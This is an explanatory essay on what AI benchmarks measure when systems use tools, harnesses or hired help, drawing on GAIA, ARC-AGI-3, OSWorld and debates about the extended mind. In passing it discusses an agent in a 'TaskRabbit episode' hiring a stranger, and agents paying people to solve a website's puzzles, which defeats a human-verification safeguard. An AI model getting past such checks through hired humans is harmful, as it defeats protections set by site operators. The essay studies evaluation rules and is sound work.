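*A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) combined the results of 19 studies of schoolchildren from 1998 to 2013. Students with disabilities scored an average of 0.56 standard deviations higher on reading tests when somebody read the test aloud. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would lift a student from the middle of the group to above about 71% of it. Gains on mathematics tests were smaller.

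The reader may have produced the 0.56 gain by removing an obstacle that hid how well the students understood the texts, or by doing some of the reading for them. The size of the gain can't settle which interpretation is right. The gain in mathematics was smaller, but that could be either because decoding print is part of reading and not of mathematics, or because a reading test contains much more text and so more obstacles for a student who struggles with print. This uncertainty helps to explain why, as Buzick and Stone note, people still dispute the practice.

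Researchers have therefore looked at what the same help does for students who don't need it. Rodriguez and Thurlow trace the idea to the testing specialist S. E. Phillips, who asked in 1994 whether students without disabilities would also benefit. If they do, the help may be making the test easier for everyone instead of removing a particular obstacle. An early version of the idea, the differential-boost hypothesis, held that a proper accommodation should raise only the scores of students with disabilities. The later interaction hypothesis allows everyone to gain, as long as students with disabilities gain more.

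Reading aloud sometimes fails the strict version. Education Week's *NAEP Provides Vehicle for Study of Read-Aloud Option* (2014) describes an experiment with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's test of what schoolchildren know. Fourth graders with and without disabilities scored higher when they heard the whole reading test. Their scores rose by a similar amount when they heard everything except the passages, so the gain can't have come only from having the passages read to them. Hearing the questions may have helped, or a reader's voice may have kept the children working. Among eighth graders with learning disabilities, hearing the whole test changed scores by less than a point, which was not statistically significant. Even a simple form of help can have different effects at different ages, and the researchers can't tell from its name how it affects the test.

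Applying the interaction hypothesis to AI systems would be misleading. Suppose a text-only model and a native multimodal model take a vision benchmark, both using the same object detector.

| System | Without the detector | With the detector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| Native multimodal model | 85% | 91% | 6 points |

The model that can't see gains 64 points more from the detector than the native model, which can. The interaction hypothesis requires this pattern of a proper accommodation, but here the detector has replaced the skill that the benchmark measures. The pattern appears whenever help makes up for something that one group has and the other lacks, whether that is an access skill or a target skill. The native model also started at 85%, so it could gain at most 15 points.

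By Phillips's question, help that benefits everybody a great deal is therefore suspect, but help that benefits only some may still be doing the task for them. Lovett's updated version of Phillips's questions asks whether the help compromises the target skills before asking who else would benefit. If the benefits are general, Lovett advises returning to the first question or considering whether to build the help into the test for everyone. Someone evaluating AI systems could build it in by giving every system the same detector. The scores would then compare how well the systems use a detector, which is useful to know, but they wouldn't measure vision.

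### Can a helper become part of the mind?

The distinction between target and access skills assumes that we know where the test taker ends and the help begins. Clark and Chalmers dispute this assumption even for people. Under their parity principle, something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that we would readily call part of thinking when done inside the head.

Their first example comes from the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Players can check whether a shape will fit by rotating it in their imagination or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen. A quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. Experiments suggested that players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, and not just to put it in place.

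Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They think rotating a shape with the implant would clearly be part of the player's thinking, just as imagining the rotation is. But the button does the same job as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. It would be circular to exclude the button for that reason, since the question is whether the mind ends at the skull. So they conclude that rotating the shape with the button is part of the player's thinking too.

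Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for her.

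They don't say this about every source of information. Otto's notebook has four features that make the case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what it says automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. But they would be much less inclined to credit Otto with the belief if he had consulted a guidebook once.

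Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that a close connection with something that thinks doesn't make an object part of the thinking. They call assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy, and illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Similarly, the nerves that make a muscle contract are tightly connected to it but aren't part of it.

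Adams and Aizawa think that whether an object is part of someone's cognition depends on the kind of process that goes on in it. They propose that cognition involves particular kinds of causal process and states with "non-derived" content. The word "dog" has derived content because it means dog only by a convention among English speakers. A thought about a dog doesn't get its meaning from any such convention. Otto's notebook contains only words, and nothing happens in it that resembles human memory. But Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their criterion is also open to dispute.

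Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that nobody holds the view the joke mocks. A single brain cell doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. He and Chalmers were asking what makes an object part of a thinker rather than something the thinker merely uses, and they never said that just any connection was enough.

This is a fair reply to the joke, but it doesn't defend the parity principle. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* points out that one could adopt a rival parity principle that keeps the mind inside the head. To choose between the two principles, we would already have to know whether the mind extends, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

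### A built-in recogniser and a stranger

Suppose a harness runs a speech recogniser on every recording and gives the transcript to a text-only model. By Clark and Chalmers's criteria, the recogniser is a good candidate for part of a larger system. It is always available, it supplies the transcript without any work by the model, and the model usually treats the transcript as accurate because it has no other access to the sound. The model has not accepted the information at an earlier time, but Clark and Chalmers have doubts about that criterion.

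Adams and Aizawa would say that none of this matters, however reliable the connection is. They would ask what kind of process goes on in the recogniser and whether its states have non-derived content. The recogniser would probably fail this test, since its output is ordinary text, which has its meaning by convention. But the language model also takes in and produces ordinary text, and it is an open question whether anything inside it has such content. If nothing does, the model has no mind for the recogniser to be part of.

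Checking whether the recogniser is inside the model can't settle the question for either side. Clark and Chalmers deny that such a boundary matters in itself. Adams and Aizawa think that human cognition happens in the brain, but they present this as an empirical finding about which processes occur where. We may learn little from the boundary, since the speech model Ultravox seems to form something like a partial transcript internally. The same recogniser would do the same thing to the sound if we moved it from the harness into the model.

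A stranger whom the agent hires once is a much weaker candidate for being part of its mind. The worker in the TaskRabbit episode had never dealt with the agent before and was free to refuse, and the delay may have spoiled the last answer. The worker was therefore closer to the guidebook than to Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can be part of somebody's mind in special cases, such as a very interdependent couple or a waiter who reliably knows a regular customer's favourite meals. So a worker who was always on call, and whom the agent always consulted and believed, might qualify.

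An agent that believes everything the worker says therefore comes closer to meeting the conditions than one that checks the worker's answers. Clark makes this explicit in his later version of the conditions, where he contrasts a trusted resource with other people's opinions, which we usually examine critically. But checking is one of the few skills an agent can show when it delegates the looking, so a benchmark that used these conditions to decide which passes count would favour gullible agents.

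Adams and Aizawa have a simpler answer about the hired stranger. The stranger's perception was real, but paying for it didn't make it the agent's.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about the recogniser, it doesn't follow that the model perceives. In their example, Otto together with his notebook believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Without the notebook, he would fail a test of what he could remember. Likewise, the system that "hears" would be the model together with the recogniser, which is the second of the three claims. Clark and Chalmers also accept that some mental states, such as experiences, may depend only on what happens inside the head. If perceiving a sound means having an experience of it, their argument gives no reason to think that perception extends to the recogniser.

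### What the definition has to decide

All of these approaches agree on some cases. If an agent hires a stranger to count the dogs, the pass is not evidence that the model can see. The examiner would say that the worker supplied the skill being tested. Clark and Chalmers would say that the worker was too loosely connected to the agent, and Adams and Aizawa that the worker did the seeing. We can also conclude, without any theory of what counts as part of a mind, that a website's puzzles have failed if agents can pay people to solve them.

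A cascade that passes a test of "understanding speech" is a harder case. One developer might define this as working out what somebody said and drawing the right conclusions from it. Recognising the words would then be an access skill, and the recogniser would be an accommodation. Another developer might include hearing how the person said it, for example whether they were joking or frightened. A plain transcript would then remove part of the construct, and the cascade's score would not be comparable with a native model's. Because their definitions differ, the two developers could disagree about whether the pass should count even if they agreed on how the cascade works.

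The evaluator should fix the definition before seeing any scores, because a developer whose cascade does well has a motive to prefer the first definition. The definition also has to fit what people will use the score for. A company that wants to search recordings of meetings for decisions can reasonably accept the first. A crisis line that wants to notice when a caller is in distress needs the second, and if the benchmark uses the first, a high score could lead it to buy the wrong system.

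Captions raise the same question for people. A history teacher who shows a documentary will turn on captions for a deaf student and give full marks for a good essay about it, but an audiologist testing the same student's hearing will turn them off.

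## What do existing benchmarks and tests of general intelligence allow?

Well-known AI tests differ widely in the help they allow. An agent taking GAIA may use any tools its developer gives it, while a model taking the official version of ARC-AGI-3 normally gets none. Some forecasts and bets about "general" AI also restrict what kind of system may take the test.

### GAIA scores the whole system

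*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general-purpose assistants on 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer. Some come with a file, such as a spreadsheet, a picture or a recording. One question includes a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The assistant has to work out the fat content from the photograph, find the standard and compare the two.

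Mialon and colleagues don't prescribe any tools, and they score only the final answer. They acknowledge that if an agent calls an image classifier that misclassifies an image, the score won't show which part failed. They accept this because later models might do by themselves what required separate tools in 2023, and because they wanted a benchmark for AI systems of any design. A correct answer to the ice-cream question is therefore evidence that the model and its tools can do the job together, but not that the model can read a label on its own.

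In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions in the GAIA benchmark correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools) answered 15%. Even that 15% involved some human help. ChatGPT users had to select plugins by hand at the time, so the researchers chose them for each question based on their best guess of what it required, which gave the model information about the task. Mialon and colleagues call the score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could do with stable plugins and automatic selection. AutoGPT, an agent that ran on GPT-4 and picked its own tools, did poorly even on the easiest questions.

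The GAIA paper also says that solving the benchmark "requires full automation", which it defines as removing the need for people. The reason it gives is that the benchmark accepts no approximate answers, not that hired help is against the rules. If a worker read the ice-cream label for the agent, the agent would submit the same correct answer and get the same mark. None of the questions requires an agent to do more on a website than click, so an agent doesn't need to post a job advertisement, but the scoring wouldn't show it if one did.

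*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results from October 2025 on 165 of the questions. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4, got 64.8% right for $666. An agent based on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 64.2%, which is one question fewer, for $122. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the best score today is probably higher. These 165 are the questions whose answers are public, so an agent that can browse the web might find the answers instead of working them out.

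### Which questions, and which tools?

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents very hard academic questions, some with pictures, that have definite answers. Developers report scores on it with and without tools. A score without tools reflects what a model knows and can work out by itself, while a score with tools may also reflect how well the model searches the web or writes programs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, lists these scores with tools:

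| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% |

The table has no matching row for the models without tools, so we can't calculate how much the tools contributed. The row with tools also doesn't list which tools the models had or which questions they attempted.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the tools. The full exam has 2,500 questions, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), but *ReThinker* (2026) describes a text-only version with 2,158. If the smaller set is simply the larger one without its picture questions, 342 questions have pictures. Suppose a model gets 60% of the text-only questions right. Its score on the full exam could be anywhere between

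0.60 × 2,158 ÷ 2,500 = 51.8%

if it fails every picture question, and

(0.60 × 2,158 + 342) ÷ 2,500 = 65.5%

if it gets them all right. That range covers all four scores in OpenAI's table. A third set, which *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* uses to check its own software, has only 249 questions. At around 60%, a score on so few questions has a standard error of about three points from the luck of the selection alone.

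To measure what the tools contribute, an evaluator has to give the same model the same questions with and without them. Even then, the exam would reveal little about vision, because a system that never receives a picture could still score 86% by answering all the text questions correctly. OpenAI's table includes a more direct test of vision, ScreenSpot-Pro, in which a model has to locate things on a computer screen. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on it under a "no tools" label, so it did not rely on a separate object detector.

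### Can developers buy a high score?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet gave a general reason to distrust high scores. With unlimited prior knowledge or experience, a system can be highly skilled at many tasks and hardly generalise at all, so a measure of intelligence has to control for both. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks were to generalise to.

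Suppose a developer knows that a test will consist of mazes and writes a maze-solving program. The program may solve every maze but will fail at any other kind of puzzle, so its score reflects what the developer understood about mazes.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, runs benchmarks based on this view. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its newest one, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The model has to try actions to find out what they do, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. People see each frame as an image, but models receive it as text, so the benchmark doesn't test machine vision.

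When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it excluded harnesses that developers had built for it. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into a task-specific system. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This fits Chollet's argument. The model could evidently read the game's format and send moves, but the strategy that people had built into the harness didn't transfer.

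### Two settings and a much higher score

A harness can also lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

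In its own harness, OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method it calls compaction. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure. People can solve all of the games, but a score of 100% requires solving them more efficiently than most people do.

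Chollet replied that harnesses are not allowed if developers make them for the benchmark or build in knowledge of its format. He considered general settings acceptable if they were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer could use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this was acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

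On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model can carry notes forward but has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these kept its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The table shows scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, and costs, rounded to the nearest $1,000.

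| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

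The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Astra scored higher, and at lower cost, with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Small differences within a column mean little, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

### Which score is the right one?

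ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" figure because every company's model gets the same interface. It also believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The first reason is about ranking models fairly and the second is about what the benchmark measures, so they need to be assessed separately.

An interface that is the same for every model may not suit them all equally. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more than others when a harness removes that reasoning. The Standard score shows how models compare when they have to manage with notes, but it is weaker evidence of how well each can learn a new game.

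The other reason depends on whether deciding what to write down is part of the ability ARC Prize wants to measure. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Retaining the reasoning gives Astra something similar, so that setting looks like an accommodation. Compaction, in which OpenAI's software has the conversation summarised when it gets too long, is harder to classify because the Standard harness leaves the model to choose what to keep.

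OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its table compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote said that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Many outlets, including TNW, repeated the comparison without that caveat. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which reduces its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from about 92 points to 55. That is still a very large improvement in less than two months of published results.

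Chollet's argument gives little reason to dismiss the 99.9% score. According to OpenAI, the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, unlike the hand-crafted harness that failed on an unfamiliar game. Knowledge could still have entered through training, for example if a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar puzzle games. A rule about harnesses can't prevent this, and keeping the scored games private only stops a model from memorising those particular games. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a narrow scope.

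ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code. That is fair when comparing Astra with people, but Astra's success still reflects its own understanding of the game, because it had to work out the rules before it could write the maze program. If a developer had written that program beforehand, the result would have reflected the developer's understanding instead.

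### Tests that define who may take them

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have been predicting when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the question, requires "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

- Pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.
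- Score at least 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from visual input, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or identify objects while it plays. It must "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like these.

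A text-only model that takes the SAT using a text-reading program would probably qualify if it passed the other tests too. The question limits the input to images but doesn't specify which part of the system must read them. The text-reading program works on any printed page, so it isn't specialised to the exam, and the model can explain its reasoning. A menu that sends exam pages to one specialised program and the video game to another would not qualify. The word "software" seems to exclude hired help, such as a worker who solves the mathematics.

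The requirement to explain is a weak safeguard, though. Models often describe images that nobody has given them, so a fluent description of one doesn't show that the system is integrated. Metaculus leaves disputes to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced a bet in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus will donate $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage will donate $20,000. They agree that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

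The phrase "with little or no human involvement" applies to only three of the tasks: writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The task that most clearly involves perception has no such clause. It requires an AI system to watch a new film without reading reviews, follow the plot twists, "know when to laugh" and answer questions about the characters. Even without that clause, the judges would probably not let an agent pay a person to watch the film and describe it, since the bet requires that AI systems perform the tasks. There is a much stronger case for allowing a tool chain that turns the dialogue into text and describes the frames, as nothing in the terms rules it out.

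Marcus and Brundage also allow some tailoring to each task, as long as the system isn't built for that task alone and the ten tasks aren't split among ten completely separate systems. They suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a guideline for what is reasonable. At 40 hours a week, that is 400 hours of human work, which seems to conflict with "little or no human involvement" if both cover the same period. The terms are consistent if the 400 hours are for preparing the system and the limit on human involvement applies to the writing or research itself. The bet doesn't specify this, so the judges would have to decide whether an agent could hire an editor halfway through a novel.

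### Aids that hide a missing ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence, including visual and auditory processing, and makes each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57 overall, with 4 points for visual processing and 6 for auditory processing.

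"A Definition of AGI" warns against "capability contortions", in which an AI system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. For example, a developer can use a very long context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) to keep a whole project in view although the model can't store new memories. Web search can also hide the fact that a model doesn't reliably recall what it learned in training. The paper argues that such workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability" and lead people to misjudge how close AGI is.

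Both examples concern memory, but the same reasoning applies to perception. If a text-only model sends every picture to an object detector, its programming skill makes up for its lack of vision. Hendrycks and colleagues also list speech recognition as a separate ability and define it as transcribing spoken audio into text. In a cascade, where a recogniser transcribes speech for a language model, the recogniser would do exactly what the test measures.

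They object to added parts that work around a missing ability, but not to parts that supply it. For example, they suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience. This distinction is sensible for memory, where they can point to tasks lasting weeks on which a long context window fails. It is less clear for perception. If an object detector worked on every picture a person could understand, it would be hard to say what weakness it still hid, except that the language model couldn't see without it.

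The scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues also helps interpret Astra's two scores. It places the abstract reasoning that the ARC benchmarks test under "on-the-spot reasoning", separately from long-term memory. An aid to memory would contaminate a memory score, but it could make a reasoning score more accurate by removing an obstacle unrelated to reasoning. A single total would hide this difference, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

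### What a rule has to settle

The tests that set conditions for a pass differ on four points.

| Test | Tools | Who may prepare the system | Contact with people | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Any | Anyone | Wouldn't affect the score | No fixed limit |
| ARC-AGI-3, official results | None by default | No harness made for the benchmark | Impossible without tools | $10,000 per run |
| Metaculus question | Those of a unified software system | Anyone, but not as a set of specialised programs | Apparently excluded | Limits on practice, not on money |
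| Marcus–Brundage bet | Any, but no reviews of the film or novel | About ten person-weeks of work per task | "Little or no" involvement in three of ten tasks | About $1 million of computing per task |

A list of permitted tools can allow more than it appears to. If an agent may run code and use the internet, it can download an object detector, as ChatGPT's script did for the dog photograph. If it may search by image, it might find the same photograph with a caption that gives the number of dogs. A rule therefore has to cover both a tool and what the agent can reach through it. ARC Prize switches off web search because a model might leak the private games to the web.

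The rule also needs to distinguish tools that come with the test, tools that a developer builds for it and tools that the agent makes during the run. Test designers can limit the developer's contribution by requiring a finished harness before anyone outside the test's staff sees the items, or by including unfamiliar kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6's score with a hand-crafted harness fell from 97.1% to zero when the kind of task was unfamiliar.

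A ban on paying people would still let an agent post the picture on a forum and wait for a volunteer. To exclude human perception, the evaluator has to forbid the agent from asking anyone about the item. The rule should also cover the evaluator's own staff, since the researchers who picked GPT-4's plugins for GAIA helped it without being hired.

A budget meant for computing can pay for a lot of human help. ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run is lower than the published cost of every Astra run, so it would be tight for a model like that. But on a benchmark of 1,000 pictures, it allows $10 per picture, enough for an agent to ask 20 people about each one at 50 cents an answer. A time limit would do more to keep people out. Few hired workers could receive a picture, count the dogs and reply within five seconds, while an object detector that is already running could do so easily. That limit would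 also cut off a native model that reasons for a minute before it answers, so it suits tests of quick recognition better than tests of inference.

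## What does finishing a whole task show that a test of one skill does not?

GAIA scores AI systems on finishing a whole task, while Hendrycks and colleagues score vision, hearing and eight other abilities one at a time. The same system can get very different results from the two approaches. It may do well on each ability and still fail at ordinary office work, or do the work without an ability it seems to require.

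Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, distinguishes task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system performs the tasks its developers designed it for. Ability-oriented evaluation is meant to identify which cognitive abilities the system has. Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014), the lecture text from which the paper grew, describes a cognitive ability as a property that improves performance across a range of tasks. Such an ability is necessary for those tasks but may not be sufficient. Driving a car, for example, requires spatial ability but also much else. In psychological testing, abilities are called constructs, and tasks are the instruments for measuring them.

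Hernández-Orallo recommends testing specialised systems on their tasks and general systems on their abilities. He also anticipated Chollet's point about developers' knowledge by observing that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, one could say that its research team had won. This matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know whether machines are getting more intelligent, but not to somebody who just wants a strong chess program.

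By this standard, most current agents need ability-oriented tests, because people give them whatever job comes up. But many of the best-known agent benchmarks are collections of tasks.

### Why skills and tasks come apart

Consider a task of twenty steps in which a single mistake ruins the result. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing the task is

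0.95²⁰ = 36%

If a task has 20 steps, any error causes failure, and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing the task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance. A test that presented the steps one at a time would make these two agents look almost equally good.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. With the same 95% success rate on single steps, the first agent would finish 95% of its tasks if all its mistakes fell in the same 5% of runs, but none if every run contained exactly one mistake.

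If an agent can also notice and correct half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 97.5% and its chance of finishing the task rises to 60%. A test of single steps doesn't measure this ability to recover, which is one reason to accept the dog-counting evaluators' remark that solving pieces of a task is different from solving it end to end.

If a task requires an ability, passing it proves that the agent has that ability. But designers can misjudge what a task requires. They may expect the agent to read a figure off the screen when it can also get the figure by running a script on the underlying file.

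In an invented example, two agents attempt a benchmark of 100 office tasks. An agent can do 45 of the tasks with code but must use the screen for the other 55.

| Agent | Success on the 45 tasks with a route through code | Success on the 55 tasks that need the screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The agents get the same total score, although B is much better at using a screen. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at how each agent did the tasks.

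### Using a computer without looking at the screen

The figure of 45 comes from OSWorld, a benchmark that a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024 to test whether agents can use a computer. The agent gets a Linux machine and a task, such as duplicating the last two slides of an open presentation. It controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short pieces of code. When it stops, a checker examines only the state of the machine, not the steps the agent took.

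Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed 361 of these tasks. About 15% require only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In one of these, the agent has to force a frozen word processor to quit. In roughly another 30%, the designers intended the agent to point and click, but scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent still has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of code can do the rest.

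These shares come from reading the tasks, so they show how many tasks have such a route, not how often agents take it. Some agents do take it. Epoch AI found that models with tools for running code scored considerably higher than models that only pointed and clicked. It also saw models install packages for editing spreadsheets when their harness included no tool for running code. If a model went from completing 50% of the tasks with a route through code to 95%, its score would rise by about 20 points (0.45 × 45), even if it got no better at using the screen.

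Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a corrected version of OSWorld, showed a top score of 90.2% on 7 August. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a category that excludes extra channels for running code or reading the screen's contents as text. That score is better evidence of skill with a screen, though an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands.

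Part of the score depends on how the tasks are worded and checked, rather than on skill with screens or code. One task asks the agent to align a text box to the right. One of the two researchers who wrote Epoch AI's analysis couldn't tell whether this meant moving the box or the text inside it, while the other thought it clearly meant the text. They also judged that about 10% of the tasks contain serious errors. In one, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit", and the checker accepts any reduction, even one that makes the spreadsheet too small to use.

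### Longer tasks and two kinds of score

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a harder successor to OSWorld with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old company website. It must find the correct amount among messy receipts and trace the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another program.

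The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and the benchmark uses these checkpoints to calculate two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints the agent passes per task. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

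The same model scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, which marks each task as pass or fail, so the comparable figure is 20.6%. Comparing 83.5% with 54.8% instead would show less than half of the real drop.

Together, the two scores show how far the agent got on the tasks it didn't complete. Each completed task counts as 100% in the partial score, so completed tasks account for 20.6 of the 54.8 points. The other 34.2 points come from the remaining 79.4% of tasks, on which the agent passed an average of 43% of the checkpoints (34.2 ÷ 79.4).

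The agent's successes must cluster in particular tasks, because it completed one task in five. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one in ten million (0.548²⁷).

The value of the 43% depends on the job. If the agent never submits an expense claim, nobody is reimbursed, but a half-edited video may save an editor an afternoon. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores 130 tasks from 35 occupations with a rule between all-or-nothing scoring and credit for each criterion. It groups each task's criteria into chains, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. The agent therefore earns nothing for a correct figure that it reached by a wrong inference.

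*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents failed the longer tasks mostly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped checks, not because they had trouble clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own errors. A test of whether an agent can locate a button would not reveal these weaknesses.

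### Wrong failures and hollow passes

A checker can be wrong about whether an agent finished a task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs that checkers had marked as failures. The runs came from OSWorld and four benchmarks of web and office work. Two AI models reviewed the actions and screenshots of every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

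They concluded that 15.3% of the failures should not have been counted against the agent. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In another seven, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for instance, required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

On OSWorld alone, ten of the 57 failures were marked wrongly, and in eight of those the agent had found a valid solution that the checker didn't recognise. An unexpected route can therefore lose an agent a pass as well as earn it one. If an agent scores 60% and the same proportion of its failures are valid solutions, its score should be about 66% (60 + 40 × 8/57). This correction is rough because the sample is small and the reviewers disagreed. The share of the 104 shared runs that they judged to be wrongly marked as failures ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across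 the four sets of reviewers.

The remaining failures suggest that skill with the screen was seldom the main problem.

| Earliest decisive problem | Share of the 122 genuine failures |
|---|---|
| Checking results and noticing feedback | 39.3% |
| Planning and following the instructions | 35.2% |
| Carrying out actions, including clicking the right thing | 13.9% |
| Unclear or other | 11.5% |

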